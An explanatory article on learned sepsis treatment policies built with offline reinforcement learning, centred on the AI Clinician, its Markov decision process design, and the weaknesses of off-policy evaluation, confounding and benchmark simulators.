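# Learned sepsis treatment policies: distribution shift, interpretability and bounded execution

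## What is a learned sepsis treatment policy, and how is one made?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, the circulation also fails. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and try to remove its source. They must also keep blood flowing to the organs. This haemodynamic treatment consists mainly of fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

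Nobody knows very precisely how much fluid and vasopressor a given sepsis patient needs. For about a decade, researchers have tried to work this out from old intensive-care records using offline reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning a policy only from past data, without trying anything on patients. A policy is a rule that maps a patient's current state to a treatment, here the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The best known is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and his co-workers at Imperial College London published in 2018. Much of the work since then still borrows its design.

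### Why the dose is in dispute

A septic patient can have too little fluid in the circulation, and the blood vessels also relax, so blood pressure falls. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* that giving fluid replaces the missing volume and vasopressors counteract the relaxation of the vessels. If blood pressure stays too low, tissues run short of oxygen, and blood levels of lactate, a marker of that shortage, rise.

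Both treatments can also do harm. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe the familiar mistake of giving repeated large doses of fluid to improve blood pressure or urine output. These measurements improve, but the patient's organs and chances of survival may suffer later. With vasopressors, the speed of a dose change matters as well as the amount. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, in *ICU-Sepsis*, warn that abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm.

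The official advice leaves doctors a lot of discretion. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours for patients in shock or with poor blood supply to the tissues, which is 2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kilograms. The evidence for this is of low certainty. If the blood supply is still poor afterwards, the guidelines suggest "either a liberal or a restrictive" approach to further fluid, again with low certainty. The initial target for mean arterial pressure, 65 mm Hg, has moderate-certainty evidence, but the range of 60 to 65 suggested for patients aged 65 and over has low-certainty evidence. Doctors have firmer guidance on which drug to use than on how much fluid to give, because high-certainty evidence supports choosing norepinephrine over dopamine.

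Komorowski and colleagues write that decades of research have not settled how much fluid an individual needs, who needs a vasopressor, when to start it, or how to balance it against fluid. In practice, doctors answer these questions differently, and learning from records depends on this disagreement. If every doctor gave the same dose to the same kind of patient, the records would contain no evidence of what any other dose does.

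### An alarm predicts, a policy prescribes

Hospitals already use software against sepsis, and the best-known kind is the alarm. An alarm flags a patient who probably has sepsis or soon will, and the staff decide what to do. There is decent evidence that this can help. Prescott and colleagues cite the SCREEN trial of 60,055 patients, which introduced an electronic alert together with staff education and feedback. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell, with an adjusted risk ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

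That result does not carry over to treatment policies, for two reasons. Researchers can check an alarm against the chart, which shows whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. They cannot check a dose this way, because the chart shows which dose the doctor gave and whether the patient lived, but not what half the dose would have done. Prediction also deals with one moment at a time, whereas the effect of a litre of fluid given at noon depends on what the doctors do at four o'clock. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give this dependence as the reason ordinary supervised learning cannot find the best sequence of treatments directly.

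*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy to a clinical protocol that makes finer distinctions between patients. In its simplest form, a policy is a table that lists a treatment for each patient state. The review found 21 studies of reinforcement learning in critical care between 2010 and 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing.

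### The Markov decision process

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers first have to describe the bedside as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- $S$, the set of states. A state summarises the patient's condition during one time step.
- $A$, the set of actions, meaning the treatments on offer.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ will be in state $s'$ at the next step. Liu and colleagues liken it to a prognosis.
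- $R(s')$, the reward for arriving in state $s'$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a later reward count for less than an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and treatment, not on the patient's earlier history. For a sick person this can only be an approximation. Two patients with identical readings this afternoon may have been in very different conditions this morning, and the model treats them identically unless the state variables record the difference.

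The central quantity is the Q-value, the estimated future reward of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. When the policy always picks the best treatment, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[\,R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\Big]$$

The equation defines the value of a treatment as an average over every state that could come next, weighted by probability. Each state contributes the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of the best treatment available from there. The values at each step therefore depend on those at the next, until the patient is discharged or dies.

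Policy iteration solves the equation when the transition probabilities are known and the sets of states and actions are finite. It starts with an arbitrary policy and calculates the value of every state under that policy. Then it assigns each state the treatment with the highest Q-value. It repeats these two steps until no treatment changes. The resulting policy is optimal for the model, but how well it works for patients depends on how well the model matches them.

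### Building the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) uses training data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston teaching hospital. The database holds 61,532 admissions from 2001 to 2012. Researchers can get access after completing a course in data protection and signing an agreement, which largely explains why most studies of learned sepsis treatment policies use MIMIC-III or its successor, MIMIC-IV.

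From these admissions, the team selected adults who met the international Sepsis-3 criteria. In the records, this meant a suspected infection (antibiotics prescribed and body fluid samples sent for culture) and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because a learning algorithm would have treated stopping a vasopressor in a dying patient as an attempt to save that patient. This left 17,083 admissions.

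For each admission, the team extracted 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors received. The data ran from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The team divided this period into four-hour steps, which they later called "quite coarse", and averaged or summed the measurements within each step. They filled in missing measurements by carrying the last value forward for a limited time, then used data from similar patients to fill the remaining gaps.

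The team defined the states by clustering a random 80% of the admissions (13,666) with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the data points and assigns every point to the nearest one. They chose 750 centres because fewer would have grouped quite different patients into a single state, while more than about 1,000 would have left many states with hardly any patients. Two further states represented discharge and death.

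The team split each of the two treatments into five dose levels, zero and the four quartiles of non-zero doses, which combine into 25 possible actions. They converted doses of different vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine.

| Level | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
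| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The highest dose levels have no upper limit, so 600 millilitres and three litres, each given over four hours, count as the same treatment in the model. When the policy selects a level, the system suggests the median dose within it.

The team estimated each transition probability as the fraction of times that a patient in state $s$ who was given treatment $a$ moved next to state $s'$. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times and limited the policy to treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often.

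The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. There are no intermediate rewards, such as for a rise in blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues justify this by citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation worsened survival. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward fourteen steps away keeps about 87% of its value.

The team first estimated how good the clinicians' own decisions had been. To do this, the team used half a million resampled patient histories to compute Q-values for the behaviour policy, which is the clinicians' treatment pattern in the records. They then used policy iteration to find the best policy under the model.

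They did this 500 times, because each new random selection and clustering of the data gives somewhat different states and hence a different policy. They then used the 3,417 admissions they had set aside to estimate each policy's value by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of care under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. Their version gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled what the candidate policy recommended. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Critics soon disputed the reliability of this criterion.

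### One patient, two steps

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman who weighs 80 kilograms has pneumonia. Between eight o'clock and noon her mean arterial pressure averages 58 mm Hg, her heart rate is 118 and her lactate is 4.1 mmol/L. Together with her other variables, these readings put her nearest to the centre of state 412. Her doctors give 400 millilitres of fluid and norepinephrine at up to 0.05 µg per kilogram per minute, so her action is fluid level 4 with vasopressor level 2.

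In the next four hours her blood pressure averages 67 and her lactate drops to 2.6. Her readings are now closest to the centre of state 96. The reward for this move is zero even though she is better, because the model rewards only survival. Her doctors now give 40 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor (fluid level 2, vasopressor level 1). If her record ends here and she is alive 90 days later, the reward for the move from state 96 to the survival state is +100.

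Suppose that, of all the patients who received this second treatment in state 96, 90% survived and 10% died, without passing through any further states. Its Q-value is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80. Suppose also that no other treatment there has a higher Q-value. In state 412, the treatment she received led to state 96 in 70% of cases and to a worse state, with a best Q-value of 20, in the other 30%. Its Q-value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. If other patients in state 412 received fluid at level 5 and no vasopressor, and half went on to each of these two states, the Q-value of that treatment is 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20), or about 50. The moderate dose of fluid with a little norepinephrine has the higher Q-value, so it is the policy for state 412.

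The calculation does not account for why some patients in state 412 got norepinephrine and others only fluid. Perhaps the second group had weak hearts, or looked sicker than their readings indicated. The sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as the core problem of learning from such records.

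### The claim of 2018

The team tested the chosen policy on a second set of records, a Philips database that covers 459 intensive-care units across the United States. They excluded 331 units because their records were too incomplete, which left 128 units with 79,073 admissions. The database does not follow patients for 90 days, so they used death in hospital as the outcome.

On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' policy had an estimated median value of 56.9 (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8) and the AI Clinician's 84.5 (84.3 to 87.7). These values are not survival rates, but if one ignores the discount, they correspond to survival of about 78% and 92%. In the test set, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the AI Clinician would prevent more than half of the deaths, in a disease for which, according to the paper, ten to fifteen years of attempts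 at new treatments had uniformly failed. An improvement that large is a reason to check the estimates carefully before believing them.

The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients in the test set received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. When doctors gave a different vasopressor dose from the one the policy recommended, their dose was lower three times out of four. Among patients who received less than the recommended dose, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg per kilogram per minute.

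The most widely repeated result was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to what the AI Clinician would have suggested, and rose as the actual doses got further above or below the suggestion. About 58% of vasopressor doses and 36% of fluid doses were close to the suggested amount. This is a correlation in old records, and the same pattern would appear if patients who are going to die anyway tend to receive unusual doses.

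Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* and described a system that had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That figure combines the two databases, but the policy was trained on only 13,666 admissions, about one in seven of the total, all at the Boston hospital. But the researchers called for prospective trials in the original paper, and in 2019 they wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device.

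### Neural networks in place of the table

Clustering loses information because it treats all patients in a state as identical. Before the 2018 paper appeared, a group that included Komorowski had already built on an earlier workshop version of his model and removed the clusters. Their neural network takes the patient's measurements directly, as a list of 47 or 48 numbers, and returns a Q-value for each of the same 25 treatments. Training uses the Bellman equation as before, but with a network in place of the table, and adjusts the network until its output for a recorded step is close to the recorded reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next step.

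Such networks tend to overestimate Q-values, so the group used one network to choose the best next treatment and another to estimate its value. The group also split the output into the value of the patient's condition and the advantage of one treatment over another, because a patient who is nearly ready to go home will do well on almost any treatment.

Raghu and colleagues estimated from 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III that their policy could cut deaths in hospital by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7%. In a second paper that year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) caution that such value estimates may be unreliable and look instead at how the policy behaves. Mortality was lowest where doctors and policy agreed for patients with SOFA scores of 5 to 15, but not for patients with scores above 15. Patients in the higher group are the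 most likely to die, but the data held few of them, and the paper advises against relying on the policy to treat them.

That second paper also changed the reward. Survival and death still bring +15 and −15 at the end, but every step now carries a small reward or penalty as well. Each one-point rise in the SOFA score subtracts 0.125, and a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2. These intermediate rewards make learning easier by giving the algorithm feedback before the end of the stay, but they may also change which policy is best. Riachi and colleagues point out that they do not have the mathematical form known to leave the best policy unchanged. A policy could therefore score well by improving laboratory values even if more patients died, which the AI Clinician's simpler reward was meant to prevent.

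Researchers have kept using the grid of 25 treatments through several generations of algorithms. *medR* (2026), a study of how to design rewards, applies it to 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a language model to choose the treatment, but the options are still combinations of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.

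### A simulator made from the records

Slight differences in how researchers clean the MIMIC data produce different decision processes, so they can't tell whether a new algorithm is better or just had easier data. Choudhary and colleagues built the ICU-Sepsis benchmark to give researchers the same decision process to test on. It is a small simulator that anyone can download as a set of tables, with 716 states, the usual 25 actions and transition probabilities estimated from about 17,000 patients. Researchers can have an algorithm try treatments on simulated patients as many times as they want, which no hospital would allow with real patients.

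The construction follows the AI Clinician with a few changes. Survival earns 1 and death 0, with no discount, so the average reward is the share of simulated patients who survive. A treatment must occur more than 20 times in a state to count as admissible there, whereas the AI Clinician used a threshold of five for transitions. If an algorithm picks an inadmissible treatment, the simulator applies the average effect of the admissible ones.

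A policy that imitates the doctors keeps 78% of simulated patients alive, as does one that picks treatments at random. The best possible policy keeps 88% alive. Random treatment does so well because the simulator has no bad treatments. Doctors seldom made gross errors, and the threshold removed rare choices. Of five common learning algorithms, the best two reached 86% and the weakest 79%, and each needed between 100,000 and 400,000 simulated patients for its results to stabilize.

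The ten-point gap between doctors and the optimum applies only to the simulator, and Choudhary and colleagues explicitly warn against using it to draw conclusions about real treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a newer simulator, MedGym, that is more realistic in some respects. It replaces the grid with continuous doses, adds oxygen supply as a third treatment and gives each simulated patient an individual response. But it is also based on MIMIC-III, so its data come from the same hospital and the same years.

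### Shift, inspection and limits

The AI Clinician's table is based on how patients at one Boston hospital fared under its doctors' usual treatment. At another hospital, patients may be sicker, laboratory results may take longer, or doctors may start norepinephrine sooner. Such a difference between the training data and the place of use is called distribution shift. The system gives no warning of it, because it assigns every new patient to the state with the nearest centre, however far away that is, and returns the dose for that state.

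The policy's advice is also hard to inspect. A doctor who receives the advice "less fluid, more norepinephrine" cannot tell from it which readings led to it or how many earlier patients it is based on. The 2018 team ranked the variables that best predicted when the policy would give each drug, and found the ranking clinically sensible. A year later, they conceded that the ranking explains nothing about an individual patient.

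The Bellman equation does not itself limit how high a dose can be or how fast it can change. Choudhary and colleagues note that a policy which looks only at the current state may swing the vasopressor dose up and down from one step to the next, which no clinician would accept. Fixed limits outside the policy could catch such advice before it reaches anyone. How strict these limits need to be depends on what the policy has the power to do. Some systems only generate hypotheses, some advise a doctor and some control a device. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that the more immediate and irreversible the action, the stronger the evidence should be.

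## Can old hospital records show whether a policy is better than doctors?

The MIMIC database records the doses doctors gave and whether their patients survived, but those doctors chose the doses without the AI Clinician. Treating new patients with a learned policy and counting the deaths would test whether it saves more lives than doctors do, but no hospital will do this without some evidence that the policy is at least as good as ordinary care. Off-policy evaluation is supposed to supply that evidence from the old records. The AI Clinician's advantage over the doctors is an off-policy estimate, so the claim that it would save lives is only as reliable as the method behind that estimate.

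### Patients whose doctors happened to agree

Importance sampling looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, and gives them more weight. If $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, patient $i$, whose record has $T_i$ time steps, gets the weight

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi_e(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment this patient received at step $t$. The denominator is the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in that state. Researchers have to estimate the denominator, because the records contain only the doctors' choices and not their probabilities. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, then takes a weighted average of the patients' outcomes:

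$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t^i$$

Here $G_i$ is the total discounted reward of patient $i$. Plain importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Its estimate is correct on average, but a few very large weights can make it very inaccurate. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes in the data but introduces some bias when there are few patients.

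In an invented example, three patients have two time steps each, and their doctors do what the policy recommends both times. For the first two patients, these are common choices, which doctors make 30% of the time in the first state and 50% in the second, so each patient has a weight of 1/0.3 × 1/0.5, or about 6.7. For the third patient, the choices are unusual, with probabilities of 5% and 10%, so her weight is 200. The first two patients live and she dies. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of the policy is −87, although two of the three patients survive. If she had also lived, the estimate would have been +99.

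The effective sample size measures how badly a few patients dominate an estimate like this. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for the three invented patients is 1.1. Real data can be almost as lopsided. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of learned policies for anti-clotting drugs after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was nearly 10¹⁵.

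The main cause is the length of the records. A policy like the AI Clinician is deterministic: it always recommends the same treatment in the same state. The numerator of each ratio is 1 if the doctor gave that treatment and 0 if not, so a single disagreement removes the patient from the calculation. The AI Clinician's data cover up to 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps. If a policy has an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the doctor at each step, it matches all 18 steps for about 1.8% of patients (0.8¹⁸), or about 300 of 17,000.

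Agreement of 80% per step is an optimistic assumption. In the AI Clinician's tests, about 58% of vasopressor doses and 36% of fluid doses were close to the recommendation. If agreement on the two were independent, both doses would be close about 21% of the time. Even at 25% agreement per step, the expected number of complete matches among 17,000 patients is well below one-millionth.

Real steps are not independent, since a doctor who agrees with the policy at noon will often agree again at four o'clock, and many records are shorter than 18 steps. Some patients therefore still have a weight above zero. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted them in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They learned a policy over 750 clustered states from 80% of 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, then tried to evaluate it on the other 3,855. On average,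 only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above gives the same number or a smaller one. Even when they evaluated the policy closest to the doctors' own practice, which always gives the treatment doctors chose most often in that state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for the whole data set, because a short record contains fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors could differ. An estimate based on them mostly describes people whose intensive-care records end within about fifteen hours. We can learn little from it about patients who need three days of fluid and norepinephrine.

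The AI Clinician's team added another source of error by keeping the best-scoring of its 500 candidate policies. When scores are this noisy, the top score is partly due to luck and tends to be too high. The team also tested the chosen policy on a second database, which guards against this error but not against the other problems.

### Predicting the outcome instead

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need matching patients. It trains a model to predict what would happen under the policy. For each recorded step, the model's prediction for the treatment the patient really received moves towards a target:

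$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

This resembles the Bellman equation that produced the policy, but the value of the next state comes from the treatments the policy would choose there, instead of the maximum over all treatments. Training repeats this until the predictions stabilize. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction across the test patients' first states.

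Fitted Q evaluation uses data from every patient, so its estimates vary much less than importance-sampling estimates. But when the policy recommends a treatment that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, the model has little data to estimate the outcome from, and its estimates are often too high. A narrow confidence interval may only mean that the model makes the same error each time.

A doubly robust estimate combines both methods. In the form that Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give for sepsis policies, it works backwards from the end of each patient's record:

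$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(t) = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t \Big[\, r_t + \gamma\, \hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(t+1) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t) \Big]$$

$\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ are the model's predictions, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$. The part in square brackets is the model's error, which is what the record shows from this step on minus what the model predicted. If the policy would never have given the recorded treatment, $\rho_t$ is zero and the estimate uses only the model's prediction. Otherwise the error term corrects that prediction. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the estimated behaviour policy is right, which is why it is called doubly robust. But the ratios still multiply from step to step, so the estimate can be as unstable as the others when few doctors agreed with the policy.

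Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis policy with four estimators from the importance-sampling and doubly robust families and one purely model-based estimator, running each on 50 random splits of the data. The rewards were ±100 at the end of the stay, so a policy's value must lie between −100 and 100. The two estimators that did not normalise their weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside this range.

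The model-based estimate, about 70, looked more plausible. However, the discount factor was 0.95 and the average stay was 13 steps, so a policy under which nobody dies would be worth only about 50. To reach 70, the policy would have to save every patient and also cut the average stay to less than six steps. The same arithmetic gives about 30 for the doctors, 21% of whose patients died, and the weighted estimators did recover that value. This was an easy test, because evaluating the doctors' policy on the doctors' own records needs no reweighting.

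The learned policy scored higher than the doctors under the weighted doubly robust estimator. Gottesman and colleagues doubted this result because the estimator contains the same optimistic model. When they used a weighted estimator without a model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors scored highest.

To evaluate a policy of no treatment, importance sampling keeps only the patients who got no treatment. These patients were never very ill, and most of them survive.

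### The argument over the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, also co-wrote this critique, which appeared half a year earlier, so they knew the method's weaknesses when they used it. In 2019, Jeter, Josef, Shashikumar and Nemati, who were outside that group, published a sharper critique that questioned whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies at all. According to a reply by Komorowski and colleagues that year, Jeter's group trained its own model on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients and found that a zero-drug policy beat the clinicians in most of its runs. Jeter's group argued that the same bias toward healthy patients had inflated the AI Clinician's score.

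Komorowski and colleagues accept the first part. When weighted importance sampling evaluates a zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, so they say the policy's score isn't comparable with the others. But they reject the second part. The AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them, so the patients whose treatment matches its recommendations cannot just be the untreated ones. They add that a policy shaped by a bias towards untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment.

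This rules out one particular bias but doesn't show how large any other might be. Importance sampling scores each policy on a different group of patients, those whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. If this selection of patients can rank a zero-drug policy first, it can also raise the score of a policy that uses drugs, and nobody has shown by how much.

Some of the reply's other objections are fair. Jeter's group included only patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors, which leaves out the decision whether to start a drug. They also trained a different model on a small part of the data, which cannot show that the original results fail to reproduce. Jeter's group also used the record of a single patient, whose mean arterial pressure stayed near 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues suspect that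 something outside the record explains such unusual care. They are probably right, but unrecorded factors may also explain treatment decisions in the data that trained the AI Clinician.

The reply also reports a test of the transition probabilities, in which the team simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average history lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. The match is very close, but the transition probabilities come from patients treated under that same policy. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens under a policy that differs from the doctors', which is the only case of interest here.

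Komorowski and colleagues concede that their estimator, weighted importance sampling, and its confidence intervals may be biased. They defend it as close to the best method available at the time, which may well be true, but the best available method can still be too weak to show whether a policy is better than doctors.

### Confounding by severity

Data from more patients would fix a small effective sample size but not confounding, which occurs when an analysis fails to account for something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. In intensive care, the confounder is usually severity of illness. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful even when it helps.

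Suppose that a vasopressor has no effect on survival. The patients in one state of the model have identical readings, but half look reasonably well to the doctor at the bedside, and 5% of these die. The other half have cold, mottled skin, which the database does not record, and 40% of them die. Doctors give a high dose to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. In the records, 33% of patients on a high dose die, compared with 12% of those on a low dose. A learning algorithm will estimate that the low dose saves 21 lives per hundred patients.

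All the estimators described above would lead to that conclusion, because they treat patients in the same state as interchangeable. Having ten times as many patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that a data set contains every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the record includes the important reasons for a doctor's decision.

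Even a recorded confounder can be lost when researchers compress a patient's history into a state. Gottesman and colleagues clustered their patients into 100 states, learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. The patients and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so most of the recommendations depended on an arbitrary detail of how the team grouped the data.

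### The U-shaped plot

Mortality was lowest when doctors' doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations and rose as doses moved further above or below them, forming a U-shaped curve. This finding does not rely on the evaluation methods above, but it does not prove that patients do best when doctors follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their own learned policy and got the same U-shaped curve. They also got a U-shaped curve for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never gives treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

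For the no-treatment policy, the gap between the recommended dose and the actual dose is the dose the patient received. The curve therefore only shows that patients on high doses die more often, which is expected because doctors give high doses to the sickest. The other policies produce much the same curve because of how researchers divide the doses into levels. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose at every level except the highest is close to zero on the plot's scale. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, its recommendation is plotted almost as if it were no treatment. Almost any policy, good or bad, would therefore produce a U-shaped curve.

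Komorowski and colleagues later pointed out another flaw in their plot. It uses each patient's average gap, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended and later a litre less counts as having followed it perfectly. They found that adding up the absolute differences instead "gives a different picture". Gottesman and colleagues advise against plots of this kind altogether. Random dosing passes the same test, so it's hard to see how such a plot could strengthen the case for a policy.

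### Changing the reward and the yardstick

Studies of sepsis policies use different estimators as well as different rewards. Komorowski's team used weighted importance sampling, Raghu's team used doubly robust estimates, and other groups rely on a model's predictions alone. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III to find out how much these choices matter.

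They kept the usual four-hour steps and 25 treatments but made some changes to the data. They rewarded survival to hospital discharge instead of survival to 90 days, because treatment in the first days is more closely connected to the earlier outcome. They removed patients with gaps in their records. Earlier studies had kept such patients and treated the steps before and after a gap as consecutive. They also removed the amount of fluid given in the current four hours from the state variables, because it is part of the treatment that the policy is supposed to choose.

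The learning algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation method and reward design. Under some combinations, a policy that picks treatments at random scored higher than the learned ones. Either the learned policies were poor in those cases or the scoring method was, so the result doesn't mean that random treatment is good for patients. Researchers can't notice this problem unless they include a random policy in the study. Luo and colleagues found that many papers leave out such simple baselines, including policies that imitate doctors.

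Their results also make it very hard to compare papers. A new algorithm may have a higher estimated value because it is better, because its reward is easier to earn, or because the estimator favours the treatments it recommends. Luo and colleagues call for uniform standards, which would make the scores comparable but would not remove the confounding in the records.

### Current practice

Weighted importance sampling is still in common use in 2026. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses it to compare a policy with clinicians on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, and resamples these patients 10,000 times to calculate a confidence interval. Resampling indicates how much the estimate might vary across samples of similar patients, but it cannot reveal a bias that is present in every sample.

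Many researchers now report more than one estimate. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* adds a step-by-step version of importance sampling and a doubly robust estimate. *EHR-MPC* (2026) uses both weighted importance sampling and simulated patients from a model trained on intensive-care records. Its policy scores higher than the clinicians under importance sampling, but the paper includes that estimate mainly for comparison with earlier work and cautions that it has high variance when a policy differs substantially from clinical practice. The simulation avoids this problem, but its results depend on how accurately the model simulates patients.

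A second estimate of a policy's value is most useful when it disagrees with the first. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation gave highly variable results with overlapping confidence intervals, so they could not show which of three learning methods was best. The stroke study required the doubly robust and fitted Q values to be within 0.02 of each other. They differed by 0.055 with the ordinary reward, which failed the check, and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding, which passed. Passing is still weak evidence, because both estimators use the same records and an unrecorded reason for treatment can bias both in the same direction.

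Policies built on language models are harder to evaluate with importance sampling, which needs the probability that a policy would choose each treatment. Free-text advice such as "consider more fluid" does not provide that probability. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) solves this by restricting the model's output to five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, so that each of the 25 combinations has an exact probability.

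The language model was first trained to imitate doctors. At each time step, it proposes eight treatments. A separate network, trained on patient outcomes, makes two estimates of each treatment's value and selects the treatment with the highest estimated value among those for which the two estimates roughly agree. Since the proposal probabilities and the selection rule are known, a formula gives the probability that the whole system chooses a given treatment.

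Pei and colleagues tested several policies on 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, with survival worth +1 and death −1:

| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (estimated) | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 |
| Neural network in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 |
| Language model, imitation only | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
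| Language model with selection | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

The language model with selection scored 0.214 higher than the doctors on the doubly robust estimate (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), but only 0.118 higher on fitted Q evaluation.

The other rows give reason to doubt these estimates. Random treatment has an estimated value of −1.498, although no policy can be worth less than −1. The network in the style of the AI Clinician is better than the doctors by one estimate and far worse by the other. The imitation-only model learned to copy doctors, so its value should be close to theirs, but its doubly robust estimate is far from it.

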